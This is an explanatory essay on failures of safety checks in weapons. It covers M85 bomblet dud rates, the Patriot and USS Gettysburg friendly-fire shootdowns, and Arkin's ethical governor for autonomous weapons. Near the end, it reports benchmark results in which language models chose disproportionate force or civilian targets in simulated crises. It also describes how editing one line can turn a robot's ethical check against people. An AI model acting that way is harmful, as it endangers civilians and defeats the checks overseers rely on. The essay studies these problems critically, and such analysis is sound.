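As with the two strong links in a nuclear weapon, the failure rates of a bomblet's main and backup fuzes multiply only if the fuzes fail independently. If they do, and each fails one time in 20, both fail one time in 400, so 10,000 bomblets leave 25 duds instead of the 500 that a single fuze would leave. But if one bomblet in 100 never arms, and neither fuze can work in an unarmed bomblet, those 100 become duds however good the fuzes are. The other 9,900 add about 25, for a total of about 125, five times the number expected from multiplying the fuze failure rates.

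The M85's backup fuze works only if the bomblet has armed, and King and colleagues count at least 20 things that can go wrong before that point. Both fuzes also fire the same detonator, so neither works if the detonator is faulty.

In the Norwegian results, 130 of the 9,408 bomblets did not explode on impact. In 95 of these the fuze had not fully armed, so the delay could not set them off. It set off 26 of the other 35, about three in four. This removed only one in five of the duds and cut the overall dud rate from 1.38% to 1.11%. Even if the delay had worked on all 35, 95 duds would have remained, or 1.01%.

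About half of the duds in Lebanon had not armed, so even a perfect backup would have left a dud rate of about 5%. The other half had armed, and their failure is harder to explain. If the delay worked three times in four in Lebanon, as it did in Norway, the impact fuze must have failed in almost a fifth of all bomblets, compared with about 0.4% of those that armed in Norway. It seems more likely that both fuzes often failed for the same reason. King and colleagues found armed duds with no visible damage, and think a faulty explosive component is the best explanation.

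A mine's battery is a better backup than a second fuze that shares a detonator with the first, because the battery runs down even if the self-destruct mechanism fails. The battery and the mechanism could still share a fault, for instance if one bad timer kept the mine from exploding and also slowed the battery's drain, but they have much less in common than the two fuzes do.

### The manufacturer's reply and the treaty

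IMI told an Australian Senate inquiry in February 2007 that the M85's "hazardous dud rate" was 0.06%. That figure excludes duds that never armed, on the assumption that they are harmless. Norway's defence researchers expected to confirm this assumption when they tumbled unarmed duds in cement mixers to imitate rough handling, but 18 of 93 M85s exploded. In Lebanon, armed duds alone made up about 5% of the bomblets, about 80 times IMI's figure. In April 2007, a woman in the village of Aynata died when she disturbed a buried M85 in her garden.

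Ynetnews reported that IMI still claimed a dud rate below 1% after the study appeared. Israeli defence officials blamed the duds in Lebanon on old American stock and said Israel was switching to the M85. An IMI official went further and said of unexploded bomblets that the self-destruct fuse "eliminates that threat", according to Katz in *Israel turns to cluster bombs which self defuse*. The officials were partly right, since King and colleagues also found that the M85 left far fewer duds than the American types, but could not say how much of the difference came from the self-destruct mechanism and how much from newer and better manufacture.

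The study reached governments while they were negotiating a ban. King presented it in Vienna in December 2007, where France, Switzerland, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom went on arguing that a treaty should judge cluster munitions by their accuracy and reliability, according to Disarmament Insight's *Cluster Munitions* (2007). They did not get their way. The Convention on Cluster Munitions, which negotiators adopted in May 2008, contains no permitted failure rate. Article 2(2)(c), which British law reprints in *Definition of cluster munition and related terms* (2010), exempts a weapon with explosive submunitions only if it meets five conditions, and the M85 meets none of them:

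| Condition | M85 in a 155 mm shell |
|---|---|
| Fewer than ten explosive submunitions | 49 |
| Each weighs more than 4 kg | 0.292 kg |
| Each can detect and engage a single target object | No sensor |
| Each has an electronic self-destruction mechanism | Burning delay |
| Each has an electronic self-deactivating feature | None |

An inspector can check most of these conditions by examining the weapon, whereas checking a 1% failure limit would require thousands of test firings and a debate about ground conditions. The cap on the number of submunitions also limits the harm if the mechanisms fail more often than expected. At a 10% failure rate, a shell with nine submunitions leaves about one dud, compared with five for a shell carrying M85s.

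Because the M85 had a self-destruct mechanism, the British government had not classed it as a "dumb" cluster munition. The government withdrew the M85 that May along with the rest of its cluster munitions. Cooke (2008), in *Select Committee on Foreign Affairs Minutes of Evidence*, confirmed that the new convention prohibited the M85. Elbit Systems bought IMI in 2018 and said it would stop making cluster munitions, according to Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Cluster Munition Ban Policy*.

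### Evidence since 2022

Nobody appears to have published a comparable count for a self-destructing submunition since, even though both sides have used cluster munitions in Ukraine. *NPA's reactions to the US transfer of cluster munitions to Ukraine*, from Norwegian People's Aid, estimates a realistic failure rate of 20% or more for the older bomblets the United States sent. But those bomblets have no self-destruct mechanism, and the estimate comes from clearance work in other countries.

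The old claim that newer safety and self-destruct mechanisms have largely solved the problem has returned. Norwegian People's Aid's *Notice of Re-Release* (2025) cites Lithuania's September 2024 notification that it was leaving the convention as an example. The organisation reissued the M85 study in response. It acknowledges that Russia and others have developed new mechanisms but says that no submunition on the market or in development changes the study's main conclusions, though neither side has offered a count from a battlefield.

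At least 1,063 people died or suffered injuries from cluster munitions of all kinds in 2025, and few recorded years have had a higher toll, according to the Dominican Republic Post's *Cluster munitions kill, wound over 1,000 globally in 2025* (2026). The Convention on Cluster Munitions still had 124 member countries in September 2026, according to Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Munitions* (2026).

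## Patriot: an air defence system that fired on friendly aircraft

Patriot is an American system for shooting down aircraft and missiles. Its computer and crew have to identify a distant object from radar signals, and they may have only a minute to decide whether to destroy it. This is harder than comparing two codes, as the lock on a nuclear weapon does, or reacting to impact with the ground, as a bomblet's fuze does.

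A Patriot battery has a radar, a control station and eight launchers. Operators can control the interceptors manually or let the computer control them. In automatic mode, the battery is an autonomous weapon system, although the Pentagon's directive on such weapons exempts supervised defensive systems from its special review.

The United States and its allies took about 60 Patriot batteries to the Iraq war of 2003. The batteries were there to stop ballistic missiles and had no assigned role against aircraft, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defence secretary. They could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal. Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft after classifying both as missiles.

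### The Tornado

On the night of 22–23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. As it began its descent, at just under 18,000 feet, a Patriot missile hit it and killed both crew. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the RAF's board of inquiry, which had access to the wreckage, the flight recorder and American witnesses. Nearly every protection between the radar and the launcher had failed or was missing:

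| Step | How it should have protected the Tornado | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | Tell a descending aircraft from a missile | The rules were broad enough for the Tornado's descent to fit them |
| Encrypted identification signal | A reply would have prevented the engagement | The battery's equipment worked, but the Tornado did not reply |
| Unencrypted identification signal | Give a second chance of a reply | Nobody had loaded the codes into the battery's equipment |
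| Link to headquarters | Show the crew what else was in the air | The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States |
| Flight routes | Keep returning aircraft clear of Patriot batteries | Planners had not allowed for the batteries' positions |
| Crew | Refuse a doubtful target | The crew had about a minute, and their training and rules favoured firing |

The radar correctly detected an object coming towards the battery, but the object was a Tornado, and the crew's screen showed it as an anti-radiation missile heading straight at them. Engineers had written the classification rules to cover the many anti-radiation missiles on sale around the world. The inquiry thought they should have based the rules on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

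Identification friend or foe (IFF) should have corrected the label. A ground station sends a radio signal, and equipment on a friendly aircraft replies automatically. A correct reply is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but the lack of one is much weaker evidence that it is hostile, because a friendly aircraft with broken equipment won't reply either. Patriot's software nevertheless counted the lack of a reply as one sign of a hostile missile.

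The Tornado's IFF equipment had almost certainly failed. Ground staff had tested the encrypted mode before the engines started, and the navigator checked the switches at the right times, but the inquiry found no firm evidence that the aircraft answered any IFF signal during the flight. The most likely cause was a kind of power failure that might not show up in the cockpit. There was a procedure for flying home without IFF, but a crew could follow it only if they knew their IFF had failed. The unencrypted codes had not been loaded. The inquiry judged that this made the accident more likely, though the codes might not have helped if the power failure had disabled every mode.

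Some of these failures may have had a common cause. The battery could reach its battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. This kept the crew from seeing the wider air picture, and the inquiry believed it might also explain why they never received the unencrypted codes. The inquiry lists "autonomous" operation among the contributory factors, but the word refers to this isolation, not to the computer firing by itself. The crew launched the missile, in accordance with their rules of engagement.

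The inquiry concluded that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But a crew that believes a missile is heading for its radar has a strong reason not to wait, and Patriot crews had learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

The inquiry made 12 recommendations, including research into how the Tornado's IFF could fail and closer coordination over the use of airspace. The head of RAF Strike Command added that every aircraft should exchange an IFF signal with a control authority after take-off, and that every kind of IFF failure should trigger a cockpit warning. The Ministry of Defence said in May 2004 that the changes were under way. The signal check and cockpit warning address the silent fault directly, because they can alert a crew that their aircraft looks like a threat before it flies home past a Patriot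 battery.

### The F/A-18

Eleven days after the Tornado was shot down, two Patriot missiles hit a US Navy F/A-18C returning to the carrier *Kitty Hawk* and killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White (The Register, 2004). This time the system had classified the aircraft as a ballistic missile, so tighter rules for anti-radiation missiles would not have prevented the shootdown.

Much less is public about this case. The Defense Science Board's full report is classified, and the published summary does not explain why a jet looked like a ballistic missile or whether the battery was in automatic mode. The summary describes Patriot's operating protocol in the war as "largely automatic" and warns that the available data were often insufficient to establish exactly what had failed.

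Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths* reports that, in another incident, a Patriot battery mistakenly tracked an American fighter, and the pilot bombed the battery's radar in response. The pilot believed the battery was an enemy one. A false classification can therefore endanger the battery as well as the aircraft.

The Defense Science Board found that the encrypted IFF mode had performed very poorly. Training exercises had revealed the same problem many times, and the panel was "puzzled" that nobody had found the resolve and money to fix it. It also found that Patriot, radar aircraft and Navy ships did not reliably share what they detected, so a battery could be "very much alone". The panel recommended repairing the IFF, setting up safe return corridors for aircraft, improving information sharing, and giving operators more control, supported by new software, displays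 and training. SpaceNews reported the recommendation on operator control as a finding that the systems had been given too much autonomy.

Giving the Patriot's operators more control would have done little by itself to protect the Tornado's crew, because the operators already had the final decision on whether to fire and lacked the information to make it well.

### Nine missiles among 41,000 flights

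During the 30 days of the war, Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft made about 41,000 individual flights (sorties). That is roughly 4,600 friendly flights for every missile, which the Defense Science Board rounds to 4,000 to one. When friendly flights outnumber missiles by this much, even an accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms.

Suppose the software recognises all nine missiles and wrongly classifies one in 1,000 of the 41,000 friendly flights as a missile. It would then raise 9 true alarms and 41 false ones. Although it would classify 99.9% of friendly flights correctly, 41 of its 50 alarms, or 82%, would be for friendly aircraft.

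| Friendly flights wrongly classified | False alarms | True alarms | Share of alarms that are real missiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 410 | 9 | 2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 41 | 9 | 18% |
| 1 in 4,556 | 9 | 9 | 50% |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 4 | 9 | 69% |

These error rates are invented, but the same calculation shows why the missing IFF reply was such poor evidence of a missile. If IFF equipment had failed to reply on 5% of friendly flights, 2,050 friendly flights and nine missiles would have sent no reply. Only about one in 230 of those objects would have been a missile.

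Patriot's actual record was better than the results in most rows of the table. It fired on two friendly aircraft, or one for every 20,500 sorties. Even so, two of the eleven targets in the published summary were friendly aircraft.

The software also has to be more accurate than the number of flights suggests, because many batteries may each track the same aircraft repeatedly. The panel estimated that there could have been millions of these observations. With two million, an error rate of one in a million would produce two false targets. The errors would also be concentrated on certain aircraft, because one with failed IFF equipment looks suspicious to every battery it passes.

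The same software could work well in a different war. If an enemy fired 300 missiles while friendly aircraft made 1,000 flights, an error rate of one in 1,000 would produce one false alarm for 300 true ones, and a crew would be right to trust the alarms. The panel accepted that heavy missile attacks call for a largely automatic system. But that way of operating did not suit the conditions in Iraq in 2003, and the classification rules did not account for how many friendly aircraft were in the air.

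### Dhahran

Making Patriot slower to fire also puts people at risk. On 25 February 1991, during the previous war with Iraq, a Scud ballistic missile hit an American barracks near Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. It killed 28 soldiers and wounded 97 people, and no Patriot was fired at it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure*.

*Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, traces the failure to how the battery's computer handled time. When the radar first detected something that looked like a Scud, the computer predicted where a Scud would be a moment later and searched only that area, called the range gate. The computer confirmed the object as a Scud if it appeared inside the gate, but if the gate was in the wrong place, the computer did not confirm the missile and the battery did not engage.

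The computer needed the time in order to place the gate. Its clock counted tenths of a second as whole numbers, which the software converted into seconds. One tenth has no exact binary form, just as one third has no exact decimal form. The computer could keep only 24 bits, so each conversion introduced a small error, which grew as the count increased.

The battery had been running for about 100 hours, which is 360,000 seconds or 3.6 million ticks. The auditors put the accumulated error at 0.3433 seconds, or slightly less than a ten-millionth of a second per tick. Their figures imply a Scud speed of 2,000 metres per second, so the gate was off by 0.3433 × 2,000 ≈ 687 metres.

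| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the gate (metres) | Shift as a share of the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 | 2.5% |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 | 20% |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 | 50% |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 | 120% |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 | 250% |

The last column follows from Israeli measurements that showed a 20% shift after eight hours. Patriot could not track a Scud once the shift reached 50%, so the battery had been unable to do its job for about 80 hours. (Elsewhere the auditors give the Scud's speed as 3,750 miles per hour, about 1,680 metres per second. That would make the final shift about 575 metres, which is still far too much.)

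The Army had the Israeli data two weeks before the attack. Its officials thought Israel's experience was unusual and assumed that other crews did not run their batteries for eight hours at a time, since the designers had expected Patriot to stay in one place for only a few hours. They corrected the software anyway and released the new version on 16 February. On 21 February they warned crews that "very long run times" could shift the gate, but did not specify how many hours that meant. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

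Restarting the computer would have reset the clock in 60 to 90 seconds. Doing so every eight hours would have taken up about 0.3% of the battery's operating time. A simple runtime monitor could have counted the hours and prompted the crew to restart, but the battery had none, and its operators could not see that the gate was drifting. The crew's judgement played no part, because they could veto only targets that the computer presented.

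The death tolls alone are not enough to decide how readily Patriot should fire. More people died at Dhahran than the three killed in the two 2003 shootdowns, but few Scuds would have hit a crowded barracks, and each war produced only a handful of errors. Still, the nine missiles that Patriot engaged in 2003 caused no damage or deaths, and a firing rule strict enough to prevent both shootdowns might have let one of those missiles through.

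A more promising approach is to set a different firing threshold for each threat. Refusing to fire at a ballistic missile endangers whatever the battery is defending, while refusing to fire at a supposed anti-radiation missile mainly endangers the radar and the people near it. The inquiry into the Tornado shootdown thought that Iraq's known weapons justified much narrower rules for anti-radiation missiles.

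### What a crew can add in a minute

A crew's veto acts as a second classifier that checks the computer's output and has its own error rates. In the example, there are 41 false alarms and nine true ones. If the crew reject 90% of the false alarms but also 10% of the true ones, they still shoot down about four friendly aircraft and let about one missile through. To do better, they need information that the computer lacks, or time for the radar picture to change.

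In the Tornado case the operators had little of either. Their information came mostly from the same radar, the same classification rules and the same missing IFF reply that the computer used, so their judgement had little independence from the computer's, just as the M85's backup fuze had little independence from its main one. Operators who see only the computer's conclusion will tend to repeat its mistake.

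Training made this worse. The Ministry of Defence considered the crew fully trained, but they had been trained to recognise generic threats, not to spot false alarms. Crews who practise mainly on simulated attacks learn that a symbol on the screen usually means a missile, which was the wrong lesson for Iraq. *Meaning-less Human Control* treats the problem as a general one and examines the Patriot shootdowns alongside three cases in which air defences destroyed airliners, in 1988, 2014 and 2020.

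Investigators study the aircraft that crews shot down and seldom the ones they spared, so the record may understate the value of the operator's veto. Tens of thousands of coalition flights returned safely in 2003, some perhaps because an operator doubted the screen. The Register describes one intervention, in which a representative of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, burst through a door shouting "Don't shoot!" But that warning came from outside the crew, and one anecdote can't show how many errors people caught. To measure the veto's value, armies would have to publish how often operators overruled the system and how often they were right.

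### USS Gettysburg

Early on 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* fired one missile at each of two US Navy F/A-18 Super Hornets returning to the carrier *Harry S. Truman* in the Red Sea. The first missile destroyed its target after both crew had ejected. The second passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the other jet, whose pilot had switched on the afterburners to get away. The ship had also targeted a third Super Hornet but did not fire on it, according to Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), which draws on the Navy's 152-page investigation.

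This closely resembles what happened in 2003. The ship's crew mistook the jets for anti-ship cruise missiles fired by the Houthis, the Yemeni movement that was attacking the carrier's group that night. TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released* quotes the finding that the group did shoot down two cruise missiles and two attack drones. But the crew also believed that every friendly aircraft had already landed, and they had marked the two jets as "unknown".

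The ship's IFF had been failing intermittently for weeks. Link 16, the network over which American ships and aircraft share their positions, had been failing too, and had gone down for about three hours that evening. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* adds that the sailors on watch didn't know the IFF wasn't working. The ship had also reduced its radar coverage so that a helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before the engagements. The radar aircraft overhead also had problems.

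Neither the Tornado's crew nor the people aboard the *Gettysburg* who were deciding whether to fire knew that their own IFF was not working. In both cases, a monitor that reported the health of the IFF might have been more useful than another assessment of the target. It could have warned the *Gettysburg*'s watch that a missing reply gave no information about an aircraft's identity.

The investigators criticised the captain more strongly than the British inquiry had criticised the Patriot crew. They found that the decision to fire was wrong given all the information available to the captain, and that people at several levels could have prevented it. The captain had lost track of the situation, and the team in the ship's combat centre could not help. The Navy removed the captain from command in January 2025.

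A veto also has to arrive in time. According to Marine Corps Times, the strike group's battle watch captain gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report that the ship was firing at friendly aircraft. The ship had launched both missiles within about a minute. TWZ describes calls to cease fire that the crew either did not hear or ignored.

Poor preparation also contributed. The *Gettysburg* had operated with the strike group on only seven of the 45 days before the incident, and its crew had not helped plan that day's attack on the Houthis. The summary in U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributes the incident to too little joint training, a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser and poor cohesion across the group. The summary omits the faulty equipment, which the full investigation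 covers at length.

Navy officers told reporters that the IFF problem affected ships across the fleet. TWZ reported that by December 2025 the Navy had spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis, the system that manages weapons on its cruisers and destroyers, and had started 15 training initiatives. Twenty years earlier, the Defense Science Board had asked for much the same combination of working IFF, shared information and better training.

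### Kuwait and Hormuz, 2026

Three American F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait on 2 March 2026, the third day of the US war against Iran. All six crew ejected safely. *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), from CENTCOM, the US command for the Middle East, attributes the losses to Kuwaiti air defences, which were then under attack from Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones.

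The evidence points to a fighter, although that description suggests a ground battery. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* cites people familiar with the matter, and Air Force Times' *Congressional report tallies 42 US aircraft lost or damaged* (2026) states that a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 shot down all three. The October update of the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026) lists the cause as friendly fire and does not name the shooter. Neither government appears to have published investigation findings, so it isn't known whether IFF failed or what the pilot could see.

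On 4 December 2026, the pilot of an American F-16 ejected near the Strait of Hormuz and survived. Iranian forces had been launching drones and missiles at ships and American troops in the area, but a preliminary assessment attributed the ejection to "incorrect targeting" by another US aircraft. This was the military's first public explanation (Pitas and Lang, 2026, *Another American aircraft brought down US F-16 jet near Strait of Hormuz*). A full investigation is under way, and it is still unclear whether anything hit the F-16 directly (Slayton, 2026, *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*).

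## The ethical governor: laws of war as a permission check

In the Tornado shootdown, Patriot's software classified the target, and the crew then applied rules of engagement, the orders that set out when troops may use force. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, proposed putting such rules inside the weapon. With US Army funding, his team spent three years designing a permission check called the ethical governor, named after the device that kept James Watt's steam engines within safe limits. *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (Arkin, 2009) describes the goal as an artificial "conscience" for a robot.

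The governor sits between the software that proposes an attack and the controls that carry it out. As in Simplex, the check does not depend on how the main software arrived at its proposal.

### How the governor decides

Each rule is a record with a plain-language description, a logical formula and a setting that turns the rule on or off. Prohibitions come from the laws of war and the rules of engagement, while obligations, such as "enemy convoys must be engaged", come only from the rules of engagement. The formula that protects cultural property forbids firing when the software has identified the target and the target is close to a cultural landmark.

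On every cycle the governor turns sensor data, maps and mission orders into statements of this kind. It then works through four tests:

1. The software must have identified the target with more certainty than a threshold set before the mission.
2. Every active prohibition must be false.
3. At least one active obligation must be true.
4. A collateral-damage estimator must find a weapon and a release point that keep the expected harm within a limit.

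If *D* stands for adequate identification, *F* for the prohibitions, *O* for the obligations and *C* for acceptable collateral damage, the weapon may fire only when

*D* ∧ ¬(*F*₁ ∨ … ∨ *F*ₘ) ∧ (*O*₁ ∨ … ∨ *O*ₙ) ∧ *C*

is true. Otherwise the robot holds fire, carries on with its mission and reports which rule stopped it.

The unusual third test is whether the mission's orders require the attack. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009) argue in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* that lawfulness alone isn't enough. Before the mission, an operator has to read and accept each obligation, so that someone is clearly responsible for it.

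This makes holding fire only partly the default. The robot wrongly holds fire if whoever writes the rules forgets an obligation, but it may fire when it shouldn't if they forget a prohibition. It may also do so when evidence is missing. If the sensors and the map both miss a hospital, the statement "the target is near a medical facility" never appears, so the prohibition stays false and the attack passes the second test.

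### A convoy beside a hospital

In one of the team's simulations, a drone carrying four Hellfire missiles and two 500-pound GBU-12 bombs finds an enemy convoy inside an area where it is permitted to attack. A hospital is to the west of the convoy, a crowded apartment building to the north and a taxi to the south. The main software proposes an attack.

The convoy is identified, no prohibition applies to it as a target, and an obligation to engage convoys is active. The decision therefore falls to the collateral-damage estimator, which uses invented figures for each weapon:

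| Weapon | Chance of destroying a small convoy | Radius of harm to civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Chain gun | 2% | 1 foot |
| Hellfire | 20% | 20 feet |
| GBU-12 | 90% | 2,000 feet |

The estimator starts with the most effective weapon, the bomb, and tries different release points. It rejects those that would damage the hospital, which the laws of war protect, and those that would damage the apartment building, because the convoy isn't important enough to justify so much harm. It then finds a point that spares both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi. The limit allows a low level of civilian harm for a target of this importance, so the governor permits the attack.

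The published algorithm stops at the first weapon that passes. It looks for the least harmful place to drop the bomb but doesn't check whether using Hellfires instead would have spared the taxi. By the team's figures, four Hellfires would have had a 59% chance of destroying the convoy (1 − 0.8⁴, if each shot succeeds or fails independently). A commander might still prefer the bomb's 90% chance, but attackers are legally expected to weigh that choice, and the algorithm doesn't compare the two weapons.

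In another simulation, the drone found enemy fighters gathered in a cemetery, and the governor's rule on cultural property blocked the attack. The scenario re-enacts a 2006 event in which the American military also decided not to attack, when a group of Taliban had gathered at a funeral.

These simulations show that the code applied its rules in the intended order. They don't test whether a drone could recognise the convoy or the funeral, because the simulation supplied correct identifications and no enemy tried to deceive the system. Arkin and colleagues call the work "proof of concept only" and accept that its rules may not capture everything a battlefield requires. Arkin later told Hyman, a science writer, that researchers hand in such a project and get "little or no feedback", so it was unclear whether the Pentagon meant to use it.

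### The operator's override

An operator can reverse the governor's verdict in either direction:

| Governor's verdict | Override off | Override on |
|---|---|---|
| Hold fire | Weapon cannot fire | Weapon can fire |
| Fire permitted | Weapon can fire | Weapon cannot fire |

One person can stop an attack immediately. To permit a forbidden attack, two people, ideally the operator and a direct superior, must enter approval codes after the operator has read an explanation of each rule the attack would break. The system then reports the override to military lawyers and international authorities. Arkin and colleagues suggest that it may be wiser not to let people override a prohibition, since the system could then err only towards holding fire.

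Under the table's override rules, an override meant to stop an attack can end up permitting it. Suppose an operator sees a bus approaching and uses the override to stop a permitted attack. The governor then detects the bus too and changes its output to "hold fire". If the override is still on, it reverses that output, and the weapon can fire. Designers could avoid this with two separate controls, one that can only stop an attack and one that can only permit it, and have the stop control always take priority.

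### Facts that the rules need

The system has to determine whether terms in the formulas, such as "combatant" and "surrendered", apply. The team assumed that future sensors and software would manage this, but Arkin's *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* lists telling combatants from noncombatants among the "daunting problems remaining". The governor can be no more reliable than the target recognition it depends on, and a certainty threshold does not protect against misidentifications made with high certainty.

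Some facts are easier to establish than others. *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (2021) shows a standard image detector finding the red crosses on the tents and trucks of a mobile military hospital. *A Cross-Frequency Protective Emblem* (2023) explores having medical units transmit a signal, so that an attacker need not recognise a painted symbol. Such a signal would help as long as nobody treats its absence as evidence that a target is legitimate, a mistake Patriot's designers made with unanswered identification signals. A farmer with a shovel carries neither an emblem nor a transmitter, and whether the farmer is a civilian depends on conduct that a camera may not have recorded.

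### Proportionality

The law forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Arkin's team turned this into a lookup table with five levels of military necessity and four levels of collateral damage. At necessity level 1, the governor permits no collateral damage, and at level 2 it permits low collateral damage. Whoever assigns level 5 removes the limit, because the governor then permits even high collateral damage.

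The table lets a person with time to think make the judgement, and investigators can read the table afterwards. But a target's value can change during a mission. A convoy that is an urgent target while it carries ammunition to the front may not be worth a single civilian life once it has unloaded, and the drone would still be using the value set before the mission.

Language models have not so far been a dependable substitute for the table. *WARBENCH* (2026) tested models on 136 military scenarios, and their compliance with the laws of war ranged from 31% for a small model to 92% for the best. Disproportionate force was the most common violation, at 38% of the total, and even the strongest models sometimes misjudged proportionality when balancing several objectives. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) ran three older models through 90 simulated crises. All three chose civilian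 objects as targets, with breach rates between 16.7% and 66.7%.

### Human conduct as the standard

Arkin expects a robot to behave better than soldiers do, though not perfectly, and cites a 2006 survey by the US Army Surgeon General's office of American troops in Iraq. About 10% reported mistreating noncombatants, which included needless damage to property. Only 47% of soldiers and 38% of Marines agreed that troops should treat noncombatants with dignity and respect. A robot has no anger or wish for revenge, and because it doesn't need to protect itself, it can wait when it is unsure of a target.

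The survey is good evidence that the human standard of conduct is low, but it does not show that a robot would exceed it, because nobody has measured a robot's conduct. It also supports putting a governor on human-controlled weapons as much as on autonomous ones. Arkin and colleagues suggest that the system could warn an operator in direct control and require a second pull of the trigger, which would address human misconduct without handing the decision to a machine.

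Matching human conduct might not satisfy the public either. In Arkin's online survey of soldiers, roboticists, policymakers and members of the public, 66% wanted robots to meet higher ethical standards than soldiers.

The philosopher Andreas Matthias rejects the whole approach. In *Algorithmic moral control of war robots*, Matthias (2011) argues that effective control is impossible in Arkin's design because an army may sometimes gain from a governor that doesn't work, whereas the owner of a steam engine wants its governor to work. Matthias also objects that the design confuses laws with moral rules and leaves out conscience and dissent.

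In *Wir müssten schon über ein alternatives Universum reden*, an interview with Reisener and Lehr (2012), Matthias illustrated the problem using rules of engagement from the Kosovo war that Arkin had quoted. One rule protected civilians and civilian objects. Another made enemy aircraft over enemy territory legitimate targets, which on Matthias's reading would include airliners. The governor would resolve this particular contradiction by sparing any airliner it recognised, because a prohibition always overrides an obligation.

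The point about dissent is harder to answer, because a robot can refuse only what its rules already forbid, though Arkin and colleagues say it should refuse unethical orders. Matthias recalled Germans who saved lives by disobeying orders under the Third Reich, when the danger came from the people writing the rules. A veto also leaves out much of what a soldier should do under the law and ordinary decency, such as helping the wounded. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) works with rules that pair a trigger with a required response. These rules can express such duties, but people still have to write them.

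For these reasons, "permission check" describes Arkin's design better than "conscience". A veto can still be useful without moral judgment, as a lock on a nuclear weapon is.

### A check whose owner can edit it

In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) showed how little separates a helpful robot from a harmful one. They used two small humanoid robots and two buttons on the floor, one right and one wrong. One robot stood in for a person who didn't know which button was right. The other had this information, and about once a second it predicted the results of five possible actions: doing nothing, walking to either button, or pointing to either button.

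It scored each predicted result with the formula

*q* = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(*d* − 0.25)))

where *d* is the distance between a robot and the wrong button at the end. The score is about 0.08 at the wrong button and above 0.99 a metre away. The experimenters then changed one line of code, which set whose score counted:

| Score that the robot maximises | What it did |
|---|---|
| The "person's" | Pointed out the right button when the "person" headed for the wrong one |
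| Its own | Went to the right button itself, whatever the "person" did |
| The "person's", with a minus sign | Pointed to the wrong button when the "person" headed for the right one |

The experiment shows that a machine that can predict what would help someone can also predict what would hurt them. It can't show how easily real people would be fooled, because the "person" was programmed to believe every suggestion.

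A pure veto is less vulnerable to this. Someone who edits it can remove its protection, for instance by setting the hospital rule to "inactive", but the main software still has to generate any attack. Arkin's collateral-damage estimator is closer to the helpful robot. It calculates how many people each release point would harm and picks the point with the lowest number, and a few edits could make it pick the highest.

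*Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) used model checking, an exhaustive search of a program's possible states, to verify that a model of a similar ethical layer keeps people from harm when it can. The proof doesn't remove the danger, because it takes the layer's priorities as given and no longer holds once someone changes the code.

Vanderelst and Winfield consider making each robot check its rules against a secure server and disabling the robot if they don't match. They doubt that this would stop a determined designer or hacker, and a weapon whose signals are jammed couldn't reach the server. Arkin's design requires two people to approve any change to the stored laws of war. That guards against a rogue operator, but an army that wants a weaker governor can have two of its own people approve the change. Vanderelst and Winfield conclude that preventing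 misuse is a job for law and regulation. For weapons, such regulation would have to give outsiders some way to confirm which rules are installed.

### Surrender, staff work and combat drones

Arkin's algorithm treats a target who surrenders as a noncombatant and sends friendly forces a request to take the person prisoner. Nardacci (2026), in *Lawful Operational Safeguards in AI Systems*, makes a legal case for building in surrender recognition. The laws of war already protect anyone who clearly expresses an intention to surrender, but if a weapon acts faster than a person can judge, only the machine can detect raised hands in time. Nardacci, who founded the Human Flag Association, argues that deliberately leaving out surrender recognition where it is feasible may deserve legal scrutiny, but does not claim that the law requires any particular design. Nardacci suggests that buyers judge feasibility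 by whether a prototype has worked in realistic conditions, how quickly it responds and how it performs in independent tests.

The paper offers hypothetical scenarios but no such tests, so the error rates for recognizing surrender are unknown. If the drone misses a real surrender, it kills someone the law protects. An attacker who fakes one may be able to advance with raised hands, which is more dangerous for the troops the drone is guarding than for the unmanned drone. The drone also can't take prisoners itself, so if no friendly forces are near, it can only watch the person surrendering until its battery runs low.

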